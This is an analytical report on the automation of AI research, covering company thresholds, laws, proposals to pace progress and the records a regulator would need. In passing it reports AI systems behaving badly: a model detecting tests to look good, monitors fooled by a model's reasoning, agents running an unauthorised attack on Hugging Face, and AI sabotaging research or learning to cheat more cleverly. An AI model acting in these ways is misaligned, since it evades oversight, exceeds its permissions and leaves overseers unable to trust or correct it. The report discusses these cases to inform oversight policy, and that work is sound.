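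Even people who agree on when companies will automate AI research can disagree about what follows, as Toner and colleagues found at their workshop. Some participants thought it was obvious that AI able to automate AI research would soon be good at most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data for each occupation, or slow trial and error in the physical world. If the second group is right, the largest effects outside AI companies would come some time after research is automated, giving governments time to respond.

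Forecasts of AI progress can be too fast or too slow. I. J. Good thought in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century. Recent progress, however, may be faster than even bold forecasts predicted. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, which thezvi considers several months ahead of *AI 2027*. But that estimate covers only well-specified tasks, on which AI does best, so AI research as a whole may not be ahead of the scenario.

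### The AI Security Institute's letter

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026, drawing on company data and its own tests. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), judged that using AI to build new models could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027, according to Inc. Russia. Their central judgement, which they call highly uncertain, is that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

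The letter warns about the current course but does not conclude that people have already lost control. Some coverage dropped this distinction. For example, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) says the letter's core message is that control mechanisms no longer keep up.

The directors did not know when progress would accelerate or by how much. Inc. Russia lists three things they thought might slow it down: a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results by itself. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This lack of evidence does not show that the techniques will fail.

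The evidence for acceleration came largely from the companies. Anthropic supplied the 26% figure and reported that AI contributes substantially to over 90% of its research, though it had not recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously. OpenAI reported that its average researcher directs nearly six eight-hour workdays of agent work each day, up from half a workday at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, this work would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares, in September. These figures show how heavily OpenAI uses its agents, but not how much useful research the agents produce. The letter also used METR's estimate, which is independent but relies on Anthropic's data.

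The institute had its own evidence for its doubts about oversight. ai-monitor reports that in the institute's evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised in 85% of runs that it was being tested, despite efforts to disguise the tests. Its good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. When the same model monitored another, it missed 19% of known rule violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations sound justified.

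That result matters because OpenAI expanded its monitoring of written reasoning after the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's monitors may fail at a different rate, since they may use different models and instructions. According to the letter, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people read about 50 of them. Whether that is enough depends on how Anthropic picks the 50 and how many of the flags are false alarms.

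### Who has a stake in the answer

The companies that supplied these figures gain from a reputation for fast progress. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, in the same month that METR published its assessment. But claims of dangerous acceleration invite regulation, so companies also have a commercial reason to avoid making them.

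Outsiders often cannot check for bias. When a parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in METR's report, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied that the company could not provide the full version or the missing information (White, 2026), so even the committee has to rely on METR's judgement.

Independent experts have interests too. METR and the AI Security Institute depend on companies for access, and people who have built careers on warning about AI, or on calling the warnings exaggerated, would find it awkward to change their minds. Agreement between people with different interests is therefore stronger evidence than a large majority from one camp. The workshop's participants, whose interests differed, broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should start to prepare.

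### What the workshop wanted to measure

Workshop participants also agreed on what to measure, although Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the dispute. The table compares some of the proposed measurements with what people had measured by early December 2026.

| Proposed observation | What exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | METR's time horizons | Unreliable above 16 hours |
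| Performance on "messy" tasks | Kirgis and colleagues' test of open-ended research | Only two projects |
| Size and difficulty of work given to AI | Anthropic's levels of automation and OpenAI's agent hours | Companies' own figures |
| Pace of AI research progress | METR's assessment of Anthropic | One company, with key evidence redacted |
| Gap between internal and public models | Unreleased models in the same assessment | One company, over eleven weeks |
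| Researchers' impressions | Interviews and staff polls | Staff disagree, and polls are weak evidence |

The first row shows how quickly models can outgrow a good measure. The company researcher who assumed four-month doublings named a 40-hour time horizon as an important milestone, perhaps five doublings away, or around spring 2027. METR has since estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. At the researcher's doubling rate, models would have passed 40 hours by about September 2026, but METR's tests could not have confirmed it.

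Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #197* that OpenAI has released another measure of progress, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It falls both when researchers find better methods and when they use more chips. Toner and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by measuring the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of prediction error. If that amount halves, the methods have become twice as efficient, however many chips the company owns.

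The workshop also proposed recording whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do. This would help to distinguish an expanding pie from an explosion, but the main figures from Anthropic and OpenAI measure the work that AI does, not the new work that people take on. A company could collect this information by asking a sample of staff each month which tasks they worked on and which of those did not exist six months earlier. If the list of new tasks kept growing, people would still be central to the research, but if it shrank while progress sped up, that would be hard to explain except as the approach of full automation.

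## Company thresholds, laws and proposed limits

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a capability threshold for AI taking over much of their research. Each promises specified safeguards if its AI reaches that level of ability. The thresholds measure how much AI contributes to research or how fast AI improves, but not whether people still understand the work.

### Three companies' thresholds

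Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The table compares its threshold for automated research with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster research | "Dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automation | "High": every researcher has the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster |
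| Replacing researchers | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers | "Critical": fully automated AI research | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI |
| Measure | Twice the earlier rate of progress, or replacement at up to five times the cost | Researchers' output in 2024; for Critical, a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Historical rate of progress, or replacement at similar cost |
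| Response | Security projects, full logging, alignment tests and outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: halt development until safeguards exist | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Status in November 2026 | "May imminently" meet the acceleration test | GPT-6.2 Astra rated High | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |

These ratings do not show which company has automated the most. Suppose AI doubles every researcher's output at a company, but a shortage of chips for experiments limits overall progress to 1.3 times its earlier pace. The company's model would probably count as High under OpenAI's definition but fall well short of Anthropic's, and Google could reasonably say that progress had not accelerated substantially.

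Anthropic gives the most exact definition, under which the rate of progress has doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In its example, a company normally triples both its training computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. If its rate of progress doubled, it would make an 81-fold gain in a year. Doubling each researcher's output would usually increase the rate of progress by much less.

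Whether a company meets the definition depends heavily on which earlier rate is used. Anthropic compares current progress with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. For example, on an invented scale, a company might have gained 8 points a year for a long time, then 15 a year over three generations, and now 24. Its current rate is three times the older rate but only 1.6 times the faster one, so it would not meet the definition until it gained 30 points a year, twice the faster rate.

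The definition is met if overall progress has doubled, automation may plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. AI does not need to have doubled progress on its own. Anthropic's September finding of no doubling attributable to AI rests on a stricter test, so METR's central estimate of a doubled pace could still satisfy the policy's wording, depending on how METR's baseline compares with the policy's.

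### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to list its shares, and it amended the filing a week later. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the amendment adds that Anthropic's estimates and expectations for future models indicate that it "may imminently meet" its definition. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News), which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic has not found any current model to be over the threshold and is still evaluating the data.

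Warnings in share filings are often weak evidence, because companies disclose many risks that never materialise. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a finance professor who makes this point about public offerings in general. The October version already warned that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them and might inherit hard-to-detect flaws. The November addition is more informative because it refers to a specific definition and the company's own estimates.

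The filing also presents the acceleration as an advantage. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai quotes Anthropic telling investors that its internal use of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to say it is close to the threshold, although crossing it would bring extra duties and unwelcome attention from regulators.

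According to UA.News, Anthropic admits that it has not always noticed significant accelerations promptly and may miss future ones. It could therefore cross its own threshold without knowing. UA.News also reports that Anthropic does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company is considering a policy change that would preserve human control over this work. Such a rule could apply even if progress had not sped up.

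### What crossing the threshold would require

Meeting the definition would not oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3*, noted that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, including when competitors did not make similar ones.

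The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's plans include an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with the company's published principles. An outside expert would review the company's reports on these measures.

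The system should find many problems that nobody would otherwise look for, but it could miss faults that the reviewing AI shares with the AI that did the work. People would still have to follow up on its warnings.

The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a government with top-tier resources could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could do so by misusing them. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic recognises that AI systems might by then have produced much of the evidence for such an argument, so assessors should consider whether the systems manipulated it. The company has promised to follow the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

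The policy also has a separate threshold for sabotage, which is closer to the oversight problem than the acceleration test is and can apply before research speeds up. It covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately able to act on their own and deceive people. Such a system could interfere with its successors' training or safety tests. At first, a developer can argue that its models are not capable enough to cause irreversible harm unnoticed. As the models improve, the developer will also need evidence from monitoring, restrictions on what they can do, and tests of whether they tend to deceive.

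### Thresholds as deadlines

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes thresholds for the whole industry. The proposals came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and the paper's contributors include researchers from Chinese and Western institutions. In 2024, scientists from several countries had called for a ban on AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. The workshop participants tried to work out what a developer would need to do for such approval to be meaningful.

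A company has crossed the automation threshold if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Clymer and colleagues recommend that by this point developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. They also recommend that developers have tools that reliably detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power, for instance to run unauthorised training.

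Anthropic may already be past this point. Kwa tentatively estimates that coding agents more than double what each of its researchers gets done. If so, giving up the agents would cut output by more than half, while laying off half the staff would cut it by at most half. In July, OpenAI's agents spent days on an attack that the company had not authorised, which shows how far a developer can be from meeting the recommendation about misuse.

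The threshold for rapid improvement is higher, and Clymer and colleagues say AI may never reach it. AI agents would have to improve quickly, for example within a year, to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Before AI reaches this threshold, developers should be promptly telling their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, and should have security strong enough to prevent people or AI systems from stealing their software.

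Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They expect most of the safeguards to take over two years to prepare, so a company that started preparing only after crossing a threshold would be far too late. They also expect automation to be visible as it happens, and advise companies to strengthen their controls as it increases.

### What the law covers

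California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks that cover internal models.

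Neither law requires any disclosure specific to research automation, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. A company could therefore increase the share of its research led by AI from 26% to 90% without having to tell either state. Fist and colleagues also point out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an escape that does limited damage can fall outside it, even if it reveals a weakness that a regulator would want to know about.

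SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This could help expose problems in automated research, but only if some employees understand the work well enough to recognise the danger.

Most of the duties for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act apply once a model is released on the market. The Act's recitals exempt a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear how this exemption applies to a model used internally to improve the next commercial one. A company could call the work internal research, but a regulator could argue that the next product depends on it. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, companies should consider risks throughout a model's development, and the capabilities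 they should examine include the ability to automate AI research.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper, identifies this kind of uncertain scope as one weakness in American and European rules. Another is that companies assess compliance at particular moments, although internal systems change continuously. A company might assess a model in January, when the model is used to suggest code, and by June let it launch experiments. Regulators also know much less than companies about the systems in use, so they may not know when to ask for a new assessment.

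Bills in the US Congress would close some of these gaps. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to explain publicly how they review risks before using a model internally. Companies would also have to send confidential risk assessments to the Department of Commerce and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to a legal threshold for research automation. It would require a report on an internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This condition could exclude most research automation, because companies instruct their models to do it. Without the words "when unprompted", the rule would probably already cover every leading company's coding agents, so lawmakers would also have to specify how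 much acceleration counts as material.

The federal government has tried to collect such information before. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it require information from industry, to gather data on AI development in private. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

### Proposals to limit the pace

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and colleagues found some empirical support for the letter's claim that companies are close to full automation. They considered its claims about the dangers and about pacing as a remedy harder to test, but serious enough to justify preparation.

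One proposal is a conditional limit on automated AI research. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that exceeded that level would have incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving more customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes models safer and society more resilient.

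For example, a company whose research runs at three times today's pace might agree to halve the computing power that its automated researchers use. If the pace varies with the square root of that computing power, its research would slow to about 2.1 times today's pace. The company would still improve its models much faster than it does now, and it would use the freed chips for other purposes.

The slowdown would not last, however, because software that ran twice as efficiently would let the company do as much research as before on half the chips. If software efficiency now doubles every four and a half months, it would double in about two months at 2.1 times that pace. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the limit on computing power to hold the pace of research steady, and they would need to know how efficient the company's unreleased software had become.

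Fist and colleagues suggest that concrete thresholds could help people with opposing forecasts agree. Someone who thinks research will never run at three times today's pace should expect a limit at that level never to restrict anything, while someone who fears an intelligence explosion would gain protection against it. This is a good argument for basing the limit on the observed pace of research rather than on forecasts. It leaves open who would measure the pace, and whether the sceptic would trust them with the power to act on the measurement.

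Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader proposal in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share filing as confirming that the company will not slow down alone. By his account, Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

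### Lost benefits, rivals and the power to halt

Slower AI progress could delay new medicines and economic growth. Fist and colleagues reply that a company could use the resources it moves out of risky research to spread the benefits of existing systems. Spreading these benefits would help a hospital that could use today's models but has not adopted them, though not a patient who needs a drug that only a more capable system could discover.

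A tighter limit means a longer delay. At three times today's pace, six years of progress would take two years, and at twice today's pace it would take three. A year's delay could still lead to many deaths, so the case for a limit depends on the risk being large. Fist and colleagues add that, without a considered plan, a serious incident could lead frightened politicians to adopt a much cruder policy. Their example is a proposed ban on new AI data centres, which would also restrict low-risk uses of AI.

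A limit may also achieve little if rivals ignore it. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest competitor. If it halves its pace and the competitor does not slow down, it will lose its lead in a year. That gives it time to improve some safeguards, but not those that take two years to prepare. Anthropic's argument for abandoning unilateral pauses therefore has merit. But every other leading company can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Only a rule or agreement that also covers competitors can solve this problem.

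Such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating. To Vima reports that Anthropic thinks the ability to slow global AI development would "likely be a good thing", but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes the scale of computing infrastructure as an obstacle to monitoring or enforcing a slowdown. Large data centres are hard to hide, but monitoring their use is a greater difficulty because an outsider cannot tell whether the chips are serving customers or running automated research. Fist and colleagues recommend developing technology to verify how companies use chips, including a fully verifiable data centre for testing it.

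They also recommend stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the US lead over China. A longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down. But the controls could make an agreement harder to reach, since China has little reason to accept a joint limit that preserves its disadvantage.

Giving anyone the power to halt research is also risky. A government could use that power against a company that had offended it, or leading companies could help write limits that mainly burden newcomers. Fist and colleagues accept this objection and advise against creating any regulatory body likely to be misused. But they also warn that unrestrained automation could concentrate power in a company whose internal models are far better than anything available to others.

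Clymer and colleagues think governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly when safety clearly requires it. A law could make these powers harder to abuse by stating in advance what justifies a halt, ending each halt after a few weeks unless a court extends it, and applying the same test to every company above a certain size. These protections would work better for a halt after a specific incident than for a continuing limit on the pace of development, because a court can examine an incident more easily than a disputed estimate of how fast a company is improving.

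### Whether a fixed threshold suits a gradual risk

Drink-driving laws set a fixed limit even though the risk of a crash rises smoothly with each drink. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because police can measure alcohol accurately and drivers know what will happen if they exceed it. The pace of AI research is much harder to measure. METR's range for Anthropic is so wide that the company could be well below its threshold or far above it.

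The table compares two hypothetical rules for what share of its research computing a company must use to check AI's work. One has a single threshold at twice the earlier pace, and the other raises the requirement gradually.

| Estimated pace | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Gradual increase | 8% | 14% | 16% | 25% |

Under the single threshold, estimates of 1.9 and 2.1 have very different consequences, although no available method can reliably tell them apart. A company would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower figure. Under the gradual rule, the same difference changes the requirement by only two percentage points, so a company has less to gain from disputing it. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which would move its policy closer to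 the gradual rule.

A fixed threshold also tends to be triggered late. If the pace of progress doubles every 16 months, its average over the past year reaches 2 almost six months after the current pace does, when the current pace is about 2.6. Anthropic partly avoids this delay by counting expected as well as observed progress. Even so, a company that began two years of security work when its pace reached 2 would finish when its pace was 5.7. To finish by the time its pace reached 2, it would have had to start eight months before the acceleration began.

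Some safeguards need a fixed threshold. A company cannot usefully protect its models against theft on only half of its servers, and an order to halt training either applies or does not. The threshold for these safeguards has to fall well before the point of danger, and preparation has to start well before the threshold is reached. Other safeguards, such as reviewing, logging and sampling, can increase gradually with automation.

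If the sharp-rise claim is right, requirements that tighten gradually with the pace of research could still fail, because a company can stop requiring people to read AI-written code before its pace has changed much. A threshold could instead apply to oversight. For example, a company might plant faults in its automated research every month and agree not to hand more decisions to AI while its checks catch fewer than 90% of those faults.

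## What a regulator would need to know

A rule that limits automation until a company's checks catch enough planted faults depends on good records, most of which companies hold. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting on how much research the industry has automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems direct, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI systems' own ideas.

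A regulator would need such records to judge how much of the research AI does, whether this is speeding up progress, whether oversight is keeping up, and whether people could stop the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures. The table sorts them by the question each helps most to answer, though several help answer more than one.

| Question | Measures |
|---|---|
| How much of the research does AI do? | Tests of AI on research tasks; trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams; how researchers spend their time; number of researchers and spread of their performance; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending |
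| Is AI speeding up progress? | Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance; staff surveys on productivity |
| Is oversight keeping up? | Defects in AI-generated work; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; incidents in which AI subverts research; staged sabotage attempts; tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Could people stop the work? | List of what AI systems may do without approval |

### How much of the research AI does

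A regulator should start with how a company divides its computing power, because companies already track this closely to control costs. Software could label each job on the company's chips as training, experiments, safety testing, serving customers or running AI agents for staff. If staff use of AI grows faster than customer use, AI is probably doing more of the research, whereas equal growth may only mean that the company is getting bigger.

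If models become more efficient, AI agents can do more research without using a larger share of a company's computing power. Suppose a company uses 10% of its computing power to run research agents, and a new model does the same work with a third as much. The agents could then do three times as much work while the company still reported 10%. A regulator would therefore need to know how much work the agents do as well as what share of computing power they use. It would also have to define the categories of work, because companies using their own definitions might label the same job differently.

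These figures reveal a company's strategy and how it compares with its rivals, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps only as industry totals. Independent researchers can make rough public estimates from what companies spend.

How researchers divide their working time is a useful second measure. Software on their computers could use AI to sort what is on the screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. If the share of the week a typical researcher spends directing and reviewing AI systems rose from 10% to 40%, that would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and it could not tell whether someone was reading a document carefully or had just left it open. Staff might also object to being watched, so only averages across many people should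 leave the company.

Computing's share of research spending is easier to calculate but harder to interpret. If a company spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, the share is 80%. If computing prices then rise by half, the share goes up to 86% without any further automation. Staff numbers may also give little warning, because AI can make researchers more valuable until shortly before it replaces them.

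Measures of the share of research work that AI does could miss a late surge in progress, because automating the last human task that holds research back would barely change that share. A regulator would also need to know which tasks still require people and how long other work waits for those tasks.

### Whether AI is speeding up progress

A company can track the efficiency of its methods by comparing the computing power it needs to reach a fixed score with what it needed a year earlier. Accurate measurement may require training extra models that the company will never sell, although it could save money by testing only the later stages of training.

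Some inventions help more at larger scales, which can distort the result. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the computing power. A company that had only bought more chips could therefore seem to have improved its methods. The measure also leaves out the best score anyone can reach, which might stay at 75% even as reaching 50% takes much less computing power.

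An efficiency figure also doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement. To show this, a company could list the changes that went into each new model, estimate the gain from each one, and note whether people or AI systems proposed, chose and tested it. If an AI system suggested two hundred ideas and a person picked ten, the list would show both contributions. It would also supply the information about AI systems' ideas that Sarma and colleagues say is missing.

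Staff surveys are a relatively cheap way to compare how much AI helps different teams. If it helps the people who train new models much more than it helps the safety team, safety research may be falling behind. But once AI does an entire task, staff may stop thinking of that task as part of their job and leave it out of their answers, so survey results are mainly useful for deciding what to investigate.

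Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report information that would help forecast acceleration as well as detect it. This includes how a company splits its research spending between people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research. It also includes how much progress is held up by shortages of computing power and data, by tasks that are hard to automate, and by long training runs. Current estimates of the returns to research effort, r, use rough substitutes such as the number of published researchers, so even a few years of real figures from several companies would help. Companies would probably share them only with a regulator or an auditor, since rivals could learn from them where to invest.

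A regulator would also need to compare the pace of research with the pace of safety work. *Technical primer*, an introduction for governments and the public that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026, warns that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what AI systems can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. A regulator could ask how long each of these tasks takes and compare the answers with the time between new models.

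The cautious forecast in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* is that noticeably better models could arrive every one to two months, instead of every three to four. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a better model arrived every six weeks, an assessment of that length that started when one model was released would finish five weeks after that model was replaced and one week before the next replacement.

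### Whether oversight is keeping up

A regulator would learn the most about oversight from tracking defects in AI-generated work, but this also takes the most effort. A company would draw random samples of code changes, analyses of experiments, and logs of how training runs were monitored. For each item, staff would record whether a person had reviewed it, how closely, and with how much help from AI. They would then record any defects, how serious they were, and when someone found them.

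A regulator would need to interpret the results carefully. If managers send the riskiest changes to human reviewers, reviewed work may contain more defects than unreviewed work. Companies may define review differently, with some counting a quick glance and others only a full check. Experts can also reasonably disagree about whether an experiment's conclusion is defective.

A regulator needs these figures as well as the level of automation, as a hypothetical example of two companies shows. Each company completes 10,000 pieces of research work a month. At both, one in a hundred AI-generated pieces has a serious flaw, and reviewers catch every flaw in the work they read.

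| | A, last year | A, now | B, last year | B, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by AI | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of AI's work that people review | 80% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Days to find a flaw that escapes review | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Flaws that escape review each month | 4 | 12 | 8 | 28 |
| Undiscovered flaws on an average day | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 19 |

B is the more urgent case. On an average day it has about 19 serious flaws that nobody has found, 35 times as many as last year, while A has fewer than one. If both companies started training a new model tomorrow, B would be much more likely to build an undiscovered flaw into it. A regulator who tracked only automation would investigate A and ignore B, because AI's share of the work has tripled at A and has not changed at B.

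Company A's staff now review 4,800 pieces of AI work a month, up from 1,600. A regulator would still need to know whether the company has hired reviewers or moved people into the job. If it has not, each piece may be getting a third of the attention it used to get.

B's longer detection time could also be the result of better oversight. If staff had just searched old code for the first time, they would have found flaws that had been there for months, which would have raised the average. Planted faults avoid this problem because the company knows when each one went in.

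A regulator also needs to know when AI systems deliberately undermine research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment or hiding what they did. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest recording what the system tried, how staff detected it, how much damage it could have done, and whether the system seemed to act deliberately or to have misunderstood an instruction. A fall in such incidents is not always good news, because models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, as Christiano (2026) warns in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

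Staging sabotage attempts in a copy of the company's research environment can help a regulator interpret the count of incidents found. Suppose the number of real incidents found falls from 30 to 20 in a year, while the share of staged attempts caught falls from 60% to 20%. If the checks work equally well on real attempts, the true number of incidents has doubled from 50 to 100. If real attempts are harder to spot than staged ones, the true number is higher still.

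For high-stakes decisions, a company could add a few questions about AI's involvement to the form that people already complete before a large training run. Signers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations, so an auditor should check some answers against the underlying documents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues list these answers and the record of subversion incidents among the information governments should receive in confidence. Chan, Winter and colleagues would add the company's procedure for deciding whether to use a research system more widely internally.

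AISI also observes that as AI does more of the work, each generation of AI has more influence on the next. This is a reason to record which models wrote and checked each part of a new model. If staff later found a hidden fault in one model, they could trace the work it had affected without inspecting everything.

### Whether people could stop the work

A permission list states which actions AI systems may take and what approval each one needs. It would cover changing production code, starting training runs, releasing models and accessing sensitive data. Companies already make these decisions when they give agents access to their systems, so they would mostly have to write them down in one place.

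Practice may differ from the list because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. An auditor should therefore compare the list with the logs. A detailed list would also help attackers, so there is reason to publish only a summary that covers, for example, whether an AI system may start a large training run by itself.

Sarma and colleagues point out that internal research agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who took control of such an agent could subtly influence future systems. A regulator should therefore also know who can change the agents' instructions and permissions, and whether anyone checks those changes.

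None of the 14 measures directly tests whether people can halt research that is already running. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments work with companies and data-centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs. A drill would show whether these methods work. Without warning the team responsible, a manager would order one group of agents to stop. Observers would record how long the last process took to end, whether any work restarted by itself, and what else failed.

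A regulator may most need to know whether a developer can and would stop its research agents. If stopping them also disables the software that monitors other models, managers will hesitate in a real emergency. A drill also cannot show whether someone would give the order when stopping was expensive. OpenAI's staff received an alert weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. The regulator should see who has the authority to order a stop, how often they have used it, and which requests to stop they refused.

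### How often companies should report, and to whom

Suppose the amount of AI work that nobody reviews doubles every four months. It would grow 8-fold between annual reports, 1.7-fold between quarterly ones and 1.2-fold between monthly ones. An official who reads in an annual report that 100 changes a day go unreviewed could be facing nearly 800 a day by the time the next report arrives. If a new rule takes six months to prepare, the amount of unreviewed work will grow another 2.8-fold between the official's request and the rule taking effect.

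A change from one monthly report to the next can be hard to interpret. If each figure could be wrong by 20% in either direction, a 19% rise might only reflect measurement error, so officials would have to look at several months together. They could collect review coverage and detection times monthly, since software can produce most of these figures, and efficiency estimates quarterly. Serious incidents and major new permissions for AI systems should not wait for a scheduled report.

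Reports also need a recipient that can act on them. In the United States the natural choice is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests advanced models. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. AISI, its British counterpart, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, but also lacks direct regulatory powers.

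MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes a US bill that would let CAISI's evaluators ask developers to estimate how much work they complete without human review, and to explain how they made the estimate. The explanation matters because a company could lower its figure by counting a glance as a review. Before a model's release, the evaluators would also have to test whether it can do AI research on its own. But participation would still be voluntary, so a company with an embarrassing figure could decline to take part.

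Britain's AISI intended to publish draft standards within weeks of its November letter to the prime minister, according to Inc. Russia. The standards would be voluntary and would cover monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and managing risk. The prime minister wants an international agreement that goes further. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists quick reporting of incidents and independent expert checks among his proposals for it.

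Laws in California, New York and the European Union cover some internal risks, but what those laws require would not give a regulator the full set of records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies may understate how much of their research they have automated to avoid regulation, or overstate it to impress investors, so an outsider has to check what they report. Ordinary audits do some of this checking. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors who award it check that management processes exist, but do not test whether staff understand the work. Brundage and others propose a more demanding scheme with four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff about how the company's processes work in practice.

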